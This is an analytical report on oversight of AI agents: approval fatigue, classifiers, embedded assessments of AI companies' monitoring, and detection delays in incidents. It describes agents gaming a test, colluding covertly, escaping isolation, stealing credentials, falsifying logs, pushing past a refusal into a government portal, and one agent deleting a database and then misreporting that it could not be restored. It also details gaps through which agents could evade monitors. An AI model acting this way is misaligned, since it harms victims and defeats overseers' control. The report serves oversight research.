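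In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to AI agents an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. She argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train their agents on them, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary. The agents would then produce more of it, making their work even harder to review.

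Their position paper draws on research into automation and includes no new experiment. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its supervisor has to keep track of a plan with many steps. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. The interruptions in Claude Code are some evidence for adaptation, since experienced users did not simply become passive. But the figures don't show whether those users interrupted at the right moments.

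Anthropic reported that people in a test caught a disguised dangerous command in only 13.6% of cases. This shows that approval can be a weak safeguard, but not that fatigue is the cause. The reviewers may have read the command attentively and failed to understand it. Sending fewer requests would help a tired reviewer, but not one who can't tell what a command does.

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to place similar harmful requests early and late in a long series and compare how many of them people catch at each point. None of the studies above did this. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest by comparing two rounds. People did better in the second, but they had only six tasks and learned their results halfway through. Approval fatigue is plausible and fits what people report about themselves, but these studies do not measure how quickly it sets in or how much harm it causes.

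### Fewer requests

The most direct remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a preview in March 2026. At the time, the tool's standard settings required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs and allows most of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Auto mode became the standard setting for individual and team plans in August.

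In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. Attackers can keep adjusting these instructions until they get past a classifier, so a catch rate measured on a fixed set of commands may not hold against them.

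Anthropic also compared sessions in actual use and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison was not an experiment. If users chose the mode themselves, those with riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval, which could explain some of the difference.

These figures compare a classifier with a person. They do not measure whether people read more carefully when fewer requests reach them, though there is reason to expect that they would. If one of 800 actions is harmful and the classifier sends a person ten requests, including the harmful one, then one request in ten deserves a refusal instead of one in 800, so reading them is worth the effort. But if the harmful action is among the 790 that the classifier allows, nobody will review it.

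A company can also reduce the number of requests by limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic mentions sandboxes, which isolate the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, but finds them laborious to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, where the agent completes a piece of work and then shows all the changes together. This suits code, because a developer can discard the changes. It would work for emails only if the agent held them as drafts until the review.

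### Approving plans and reading summaries

If the manager approves a plan at the start, she makes one decision instead of hundreds, and she makes it while every record is still in place. A plan that stated the rule for finding duplicates would have given her a chance to reject that rule. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into plans because they found it better to settle a design in advance than to change the code afterwards.

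Several participants then assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and judged the finished work largely by the quality of the plan. But agents don't always keep to their plans, and no plan covers everything. In the aquarium task, the agent decided to estimate a child's price only after it failed to find one, so no one could have approved or rejected that decision beforehand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent to the right degree.

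Plan approval therefore needs a second check for whatever the agent decides along the way. A summary at the end could provide this check if it focused on those decisions. The summaries tested so far have saved a little time at best and have not helped people recognise more errors. Including something the agent did not write, such as the list of deleted customers straight from the database, would probably help. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the software could also point out which requirements nobody has tested yet, but they have not tried this.

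### Interruption by exception

Under this arrangement, the agent works alone until it or a monitor finds something that needs a person. Claude Code already does this to some extent, stopping to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. People do respond to rare, clear requests. Participants in the study of manipulative websites almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to, for example before it placed an order.

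Supervisors did not always decide well, even when Operator asked for help. They gave in to the manipulation most often on the five websites where it had asked. A person who has not been following the agent's work has to figure out what happened before answering, and a request to accept or refuse does not help with that. Some Magentic-UI users also wanted to be able to tell the agent what to do instead.

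Tang and colleagues recommend that a request show which parts of a page the agent has read, which options it considered and what looked suspicious. At the mail-order company, the manager could judge a request that listed pairs of customers with different first names, beginning with Andreas and Anna Keller. This design is also a proposal, and given the experience with green ticks, a company should test whether it improves decisions or only makes people more confident in them.

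The arrangement also works only if the agent or a monitor recognises the exception. The mail-order agent did not treat its rule as doubtful, so it would not have asked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people missed most of the hidden faults, which gave no signal. If a monitor supplies the signal instead, whether people keep reading its alerts again depends on how many are false alarms.

### Testing the reviewers

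A company can plant errors to test whether any of these remedies works. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known mistakes into the agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or swap tasks with a colleague. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags.

Measuring one reviewer precisely takes many planted requests. If she catches 8 of 20, her measured rate is 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be anything from about 20% to over 60%. Planting requests is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may use the results to judge staff. A company could avoid much of this problem by pooling a whole team's results, which would also give a more precise figure. If it planted similar errors before and after reducing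 the number of requests, it would learn whether its reviewers read the remaining ones more carefully.

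## Inspections from inside AI companies and from outside

A company can plant errors to test its own reviewers, but outsiders must trust its account of the results unless independent assessors check it. So far, these assessors have worked mostly with the companies that develop the most advanced models. Those companies also run many agents on their own research and software. A remote assessor tests the model and reads documents from outside the company, while an embedded assessor has roughly the same access as an employee.

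### What a remote assessor can test

In June, the non-profit METR (2026) published a typical remote assessment, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the model through an API, an interface for programs. METR could also query a version without the usual safety restrictions and read the model's unedited chain of thought. METR began to measure how well the model performed software tasks, and OpenAI sent updated answers to a questionnaire.

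A test like this measures what a model can do on tasks that an outsider sets. It doesn't show which permissions the same model has inside OpenAI, or whether a monitor reads its tool calls there. A remote assessor relies on the company to report those facts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal model and answered detailed questions about their use of AI and their monitoring. A remote assessor can check such answers for contradictions but cannot compare them with the running system.

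Even an accurate answer can mislead. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's statement that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Readers could not have known from the percentage which runs the monitoring missed.

### What an embedded assessor adds

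An embedded assessor can use three sources that Charnock and colleagues describe in their paper for GovAI, a research organisation:

- **Live systems.** Besides sending test traffic through the monitoring system, she can examine the rules that assign some traffic to a strong monitor and the rest to a cheaper one.
- **Staff.** Engineers can explain practices that nobody has written down, and she can attend the meetings where people decide how to respond to an incident.
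- **Internal records.** Agent logs, incident reports and lists of past alarms show how the system has worked in practice.

Much of the benefit comes from comparing the three. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to look at every serious alarm within an hour. The list of alarms would show how long each one waited, and the staff could explain any delays. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine this stage because AI companies often check agents' work only afterwards, so the harm may already be done before anyone reads the alarm.

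### Five benefits and three difficulties

GovAI's paper, from September 2026, claims five benefits for embedded assessment:

1. A company can show sensitive material on its own devices and premises, which is safer than giving an outsider access over the internet.
2. Assessors can examine risks that depend on the company's own systems, which change too often to reproduce reliably elsewhere.
3. They can investigate more deeply and follow up unexpected findings.
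4. They can find weaknesses before these cause an incident.
5. After an incident they can start work sooner, because they already have a contract, an account and some knowledge of the systems.

METR's own experience somewhat supports the first claim. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious.

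The paper also discusses three difficulties. Assessors may learn trade secrets, they may find something embarrassing or unlawful, and their work takes up time on both sides.

Charnock and colleagues think companies will largely have to accept the second risk, because assessments are meant to find such problems. But as long as assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes legal risks it could avoid by refusing. For example, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems.

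The length of an inspection can be hard to predict. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but needed six. The AI-assisted part of their analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

### The pilot at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring to find its weaknesses. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems and made staff available for questions. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

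Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic fixed some of them, including one in less than 24 hours. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

He also expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a model working against the company, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular one. For example, if each attack had a 10% chance of detection, independent of the others, the company would have an 88% chance of catching at least one in 20, but would miss 18 on average. Days or weeks may be soon enough to discover that a model is untrustworthy, but not to stop it from deleting a database. He did not measure the delay, so the estimate is one expert's judgement.

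Rein's confidence in the monitoring depended partly on how little the agents knew about it. He showed several models 32 ideas for evading Anthropic's controls, half of which a person had judged good and half bad, and asked the models to tell them apart. The best model got 59% right, or about 19 of the 32, compared with 16 expected from guessing. A researcher who specialises in monitoring got about 90% right on a sample of 12. These were the models of early March, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

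It is unclear how many of the weaknesses a remote assessor would have found. Rein considers many of them easy to guess and many others far from obvious without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Charnock and colleagues cite only the second group in support of embedded assessment. Still, an outsider who guesses at a weakness cannot test whether it exists, so embedded access would help with both groups.

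### The pilot at OpenAI

The second pilot took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. It was separate from the six-day Hugging Face investigation, which is the OpenAI case that GovAI's paper discusses. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe their access:

- OpenAI's internal code and documentation
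- the instructions and settings of its monitors
- interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers who worked on monitoring, safety and security

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the two worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and that someone accompanied them on site.

They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could disable or evade the monitoring. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, although OpenAI was already changing it.

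For the first aim, they estimated how much traffic was "eligible", meaning that the system was set up to monitor it. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) puts the eligible share at between 75% and 94% for internal agents that used the Responses API (an OpenAI interface for sending requests to models) and ran on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. The true share for these agents could be higher or lower. For OpenAI's internal Codex agents, the eligible share was 99.2%.

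In the first range, the unmonitored share could be as low as 6% or as high as 25%. If harmful cases were spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor with 80% recall would catch between 60% and 75% of them. The Codex figure leaves out 0.8% of the traffic, at least eight times the share in OpenAI's earlier statement, although the two figures may not cover the same traffic.

Monitors can also miss traffic that is eligible for monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a fault left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July, so monitors read only about 89% of the total. OpenAI's staff noticed the fault before the assessors arrived and fixed it during the assessors' visit. The system also did not cover reinforcement learning when the pilot began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring rules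 to training runs in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

The assessors found several weaknesses. CNA reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

### Checking agents while they work

OpenAI's monitor read an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to its user. An agent that kept working could therefore postpone the check indefinitely. Constantin notes that the assessors could not determine whether any agent had done so. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian news article, the assessors advised OpenAI to check agents at regular intervals of minutes or messages, as well as at the end of a task. They also recommended confirming that the checks happen and separating the agents more strictly from the monitoring system.

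Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and works for three hours before it reports back. If the monitor checks only at the end, the agent will have taken 3,600 actions before the first check. If it checks every ten minutes, the agent takes only 200 actions between checks.

A limit set in messages works better than one set in minutes for an agent that does a lot of damage in a few minutes. The mail-order agent's run took seven minutes, so a check every ten minutes would have come too late. A check after every third tool call would have come after the agent wrote its script but before it ran the script. That check would have prevented the deletions only if the agent had waited for the result and the monitor had recognised the faulty rule.

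Frequent checks can greatly increase how much a monitor reads. If a run has 200 messages and the monitor rereads everything after every ten, it reads 2,100 messages instead of 200. Reading only the ten new messages each time would keep the total at 200, but the monitor might then miss a plan that the agent carries out over several intervals.

### How long, how often and who learns the result

Charnock and colleagues recommend much more than the pilots provided. The last column of the table gives the source of support for each recommendation.

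| Choice | Options | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous | The OpenAI investigation outgrew its planned two days; inspectors stay permanently in some other industries |
| Timing | When the company chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Until continuous assessment is possible, regular reviews and extra ones after serious incidents or major changes | The Hugging Face investigation followed an incident; other industries have regular and surprise inspections |
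| Publication | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with a narrow right for the company to redact | METR's earlier reports; California's default schedule for companies to report on the risks of internal AI use |
| Escalation | No procedure, or referral to a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government in the most serious cases | Mainly argument; METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure |

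The pilots showed that AI companies can host assessors without apparent harm and that one or two people can find unknown weaknesses within three weeks. At Anthropic, they also showed that a company can act quickly on the findings. They did not compare embedded assessors with remote ones on the same system, and they were too short to show whether assessments prevent incidents. Neither pilot appears to have measured how long it takes before a person looks at an alarm, although a team working continuously could.

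The case for permanent and unannounced inspection therefore rests largely on analogy with other industries. In the United States, the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. No one in the country may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. International nuclear inspectors, American drug inspectors and British food inspectors make unannounced visits.

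These examples show that companies with dangerous materials or valuable secrets can work with inspectors on their premises. They are weaker evidence that assessors will make AI companies safer. A slaughterhouse has to stop work if the inspector is absent, whereas an AI company can decline to invite assessors back. Inspectors in older industries can also compare what they see with established rules, but AI companies have no comparable standard for how much of their agents' traffic they must monitor or how quickly someone must read an alarm.

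One argument for continuous assessment is that AI companies change their monitoring so often that findings soon become outdated. The public summary of the OpenAI pilot appeared ten weeks after the visit ended and described a system that OpenAI had begun to change before the assessors left.

### Trade secrets and independence

According to The Straits Times, AI companies worry that assessors working inside their offices could take confidential information to competitors. An assessor may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn how engineers solve a problem without copying any documents. Companies can reduce the risk by escorting assessors, giving them company laptops and checking any notes they take out of the building. They can also require assessors to wait before joining a competitor. American law, for example, requires certain senior bank examiners to wait a year before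 working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor bound by such a restriction could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor at once.

Critics worry about the opposite problem, that the company has too much control over the assessor. After the Hugging Face investigation, some argued that nobody should call a report independent if OpenAI could redact it and deny its authors future access. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues recognise that assessors may soften their findings if they need the company's cooperation for their next job.

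The monitoring pilot at OpenAI had similar limits. The assessors gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not disclose the redacted material themselves, as they could in some earlier assessments. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports their explanation that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the system. They expect future assessments to be more open. For now, the public cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether the redactions concealed anything important.

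Remote assessors are not necessarily freer, since METR's independence in the following two cases depended more on the contract than on where it worked. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. But METR did not need the four companies' approval to publish the *Frontier Risk Report*, and it stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

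Besides editorial control, Charnock and colleagues want assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, refuse payments that depend on the findings and tell readers whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions. Replacing assessors regularly could keep them from getting too close to the staff, but each new assessor would have to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified.

### After the commitments of September 2026

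In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving an external team continuing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive information and some other confidential material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The effect of this rule would depend on who decides what counts as commercially sensitive, since the term could cover a lot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised independent assessors access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

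There is little public sign yet of the permanent arrangements. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes the results of the OpenAI pilot, which ended before the commitments, and two reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The list includes no announcement of a permanent team at either company, although another organisation could have supplied one. According to UA.News, OpenAI told CNBC that the pilot would help shape its future work with outside assessors.

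## Incident reports: how long it took to notice

Only an incident shows how long a company takes to notice real harm, though assessors can describe how its monitoring works. Six dates matter in each incident: when the first harmful act happened, when it was first recorded, when someone first noticed it, when the incident was contained, when those affected were told and when the incident was made public. For most incidents, at least half of these dates are unknown. The exception is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, because the company whose agents carried it out, the company they attacked and a group of outside investigators all published accounts.

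### Three days in July

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran without some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Many agents given one of these tasks started looking for a way to cheat.

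*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used an improvised message board inside Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

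The agents first got internal data out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. The delays below start from that moment, although agents had already broken into a program run by another company's customer on 9 July. The damage then grew as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first harmful act |
|---|---|---:|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data | – |
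| 11 July, 05:04 | Hugging Face's credentials appear on the agents' message board | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| 12 July, 16:18 | Agents hold database credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services | 36 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last action, after Hugging Face has cut their access | 58 hours |

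The last of these times comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an article by the security firm noze. The others come from OpenAI's report.

Someone would have had to react within 26 minutes to keep the credentials from spreading. A person who noticed on Saturday evening could still have protected the source code, but by the end of that day the agents had carried out about 71% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed.

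### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If the week began on Monday, the company noticed between about 43 and 58 hours after the first harmful act.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it found the intrusion by connecting several of them. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so no one understood the full extent of the attack while it was happening. The weekend may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

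Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own servers, and it recorded more than 17,000 events. It could not see who had sent the agents or which model they used, so it reported an unknown attacker to the police. Chocron and colleagues describe any service that an agent harms as being in this position. Hugging Face's investigation turned up OpenAI's Artifactory address, but it is unclear when staff found it or whether they recognised it before OpenAI got in touch.

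OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. This activity came from agents attacking OpenAI itself, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

The connection between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach emerged on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts a talk in which OpenAI said it had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's report is more cautious and mentions two such credentials. OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging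 Face systems, companies say*).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI did, although OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages. Hugging Face had a working monitor, while OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on these tests and nobody was reading its records. The difference in timing therefore does not show that a remote monitor detects an intrusion sooner than an embedded one.

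In the replay described earlier, OpenAI's expanded monitoring raised the alert more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has acknowledged using hindsight to improve its searches of old runs for this kind of behaviour. If it also used hindsight to adjust the monitor, the replay overstates how well the monitor would have worked in July. OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many other alerts the security team would have had to handle that week.

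### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem long before the alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The main ones in OpenAI's technical report are these:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Unknown |
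| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, cancelled credentials, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |

The alert on 27 June was fairly quick, coming at most 28 hours after agents gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before. The responders correctly identified the alert's source. They did not consider what they found dangerous enough to stop the test, and the agents kept control for another eight days.

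After the repair, agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board, although one of its teams had seen agents using such a board in May. A single figure for detection delay does not show this difference between the team and the leaders. Agents first succeeded in using Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May. The delay from that date is close to zero if it ends when the team saw the activity, and almost eight weeks if it ends when OpenAI began to shut the tests down.

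OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This stricter rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the alert was true. The rule would work less well if staff called an alert false whenever they could explain it. In June, the responders' explanation was that the agents were taking part in a security test.

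The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. Two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring software. Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. Full containment took longer. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, shut down the models from the same family by 23 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

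### What the delay taught the model

The slow response in May had another consequence that most companies would not face, because OpenAI was still training models in this environment. According to Willison, on 11 June, about two weeks after the team had seen the message board, OpenAI began training the model that later led the attack. The board and the route to the internet were available during that training. If OpenAI had removed both in May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn to use them.

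OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some behaviour of this kind. In one case, an agent that had to reproduce a hidden program found a way to copy it and received a reward. During one of the training runs that produced the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more frequent.

Ordinary deployers don't usually train their agents on the agents' daily work, so an unnoticed fault may recur, but training is less likely to reinforce it. A company that does train on this work can review the logs afterwards to find out what went wrong, but it then has to retrain the model or, as OpenAI did on 25 July, stop using it.

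The unsolved tasks might have helped OpenAI decide where to look, since they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A company could watch such runs most closely if it tracks which tasks its agents repeatedly fail.

### Reports of earlier probing

*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face on 13 May, two months before the intrusion. The date is right, but OpenAI had already published it in its report of 26 August.

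On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and suspected it had come from Hugging Face. The agent searched the website and used a Hugging Face user's access token, which someone had left exposed online, to look for the file. On 26 May, other agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for their internet traffic.

OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the activity of 26 May with the July intrusion, and that the May activity took place in an unrelated project. "Infiltrated" is therefore too strong if it suggests that agents had been inside Hugging Face's own systems since May. They had used other people's accounts, which is unauthorised but much less serious than controlling the servers.

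OpenAI's report appeared 105 days after the first use of a token. It doesn't say when anyone at OpenAI first noticed that use, or whether the tokens' owners have heard about it. Hugging Face would have found requests made with the tokens hard to spot, because a request with a valid token looks much like one from the user.

### Agents that altered their own records

All these dates depend on logs, and some of the agents tried to falsify theirs. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task honestly. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained small but successful falsifications. Some showed one command while the computer ran another.

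The Indian Express reports the first figure as the share of agents that had tried to alter their records, a stronger claim than the investigators made. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, or the companies' staff and the investigators may define a successful falsification differently. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, OpenAI's records of tool calls are weaker evidence, and comparing them with Hugging Face's records is more valuable.

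The agents discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning would have seen a plan to mislead the scorer, which it could have missed if it had read only the tool calls.

The companies' reconstructions also differ in places. Hugging Face's reconstruction shows agents running commands in the other company's customer program from 04:01 on 9 July, while the first such entry in OpenAI's table is at 08:30. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to the tasks, whereas the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

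OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike help check its findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming it was not part of their work. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The main sequence of events is well supported because the attacker's and the victim's logs match, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June.

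### The Australian Medicare portal

The delay was much longer in the second incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to summarise publicly available data on medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

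The exact day in August when OpenAI found out is unknown. If it was 1 August, the access went unnoticed for 44 days and the government heard about it 40 days later. If it was 31 August, the access went unnoticed for 74 days and the government heard 10 days later. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would cover only the second period.

The Indian Express dates OpenAI's disclosures about Australian and American government websites to 23 September and later, so the public learned of the access at least 97 days after it happened. It is unknown whether anyone at the portal noticed anything before OpenAI's message.

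In principle, both OpenAI and the portal's staff could have seen the access in June. OpenAI had the information needed to recognise it as a violation, because the agent's trajectory would contain the task, the refusal the agent met and the second route it tried. The portal's log would probably contain the requests but not show that the agent had been asked only to summarise public data, so a successful request may have looked like any other to the portal's staff.

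Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told the newspaper that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by another attempt as a warning sign. This rule would have caught this case. But agents are often refused for innocent reasons, such as a broken link or an expired password, and they are useful partly because they try another way. If this happened in 2% of a company's 2,000 daily tasks, the rule would produce 40 alarms a day, which would take two hours to review at three minutes each. A company could manage that, but not a rate of 20%. It could reduce the number of alarms by applying the rule only when the second attempt reaches a system that requires a login.

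Arora also sees a more basic difficulty in deciding what an agent is allowed to do. Many organisations never write this down, so their monitors compare the agent's actions with a vague idea of good behaviour. In the Medicare case, an instruction to use only pages that anyone can open would have given a monitor a definite rule to check.

### Shorter records

The public knows less about four other incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during tests that went back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. Readers can calculate from the companies' dates how long the incidents took to become public, but not how long the harm went unnoticed.

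The two-hour data exposure at Meta happened in March 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen do not say who caught it or how. Two hours is short compared with most of the other delays.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the investor whose project it was, noticed the loss himself and described it on social media. The agent had told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Of these cases, his is closest to the mail-order company's, because the agent was working for an ordinary customer and damaged the customer's own records.

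The table lists the incidents. Each delay is counted from the first harmful act. Where a source gives only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident and first harmful act | First record | First person to notice | Containment | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | At once, in both companies' logs | Hugging Face's staff, 43–58 hours | Hugging Face: within 58 hours. OpenAI: began after 8.5 days | OpenAI to Hugging Face: 9 days | Hugging Face: 5 days. OpenAI: 10 days |
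| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI's staff, 44–74 days, unless the portal's staff noticed earlier | Unknown | 84 days | At least 97 days |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 days |
| Google, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 93–152 days |
| Meta, March 2026 | Unknown | Person unknown, 2 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
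| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | The user, delay unknown | Unknown | The user found out himself | Within days |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 | Alert within 15 minutes | OpenAI's staff, about 18 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run, time unknown | Unknown | Within a week |

The unknown entries limit what anyone can learn from the table. The date of the first record is missing most often, although the company that runs the agent can usually find it in its own logs. When a company publishes only the dates of the incident and its announcement, outsiders can't tell whether the monitor missed the act or raised an alert that nobody read.

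### The training run of 20 September

The September breach described earlier (last row) is the best evidence so far that an AI company can notice an agent's violation quickly. A person was reviewing the alert after about 18 minutes, and OpenAI then stopped the run.

In July, OpenAI had taken more than eight days to raise the alert that eventually led it to the Hugging Face intrusion. It had since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing, connected that monitoring to a system that calls staff at any hour, and told staff when to pause a run. After the events of the summer, staff were also more likely to take an alert seriously. One incident isn't enough to tell how much each of these changes contributed.

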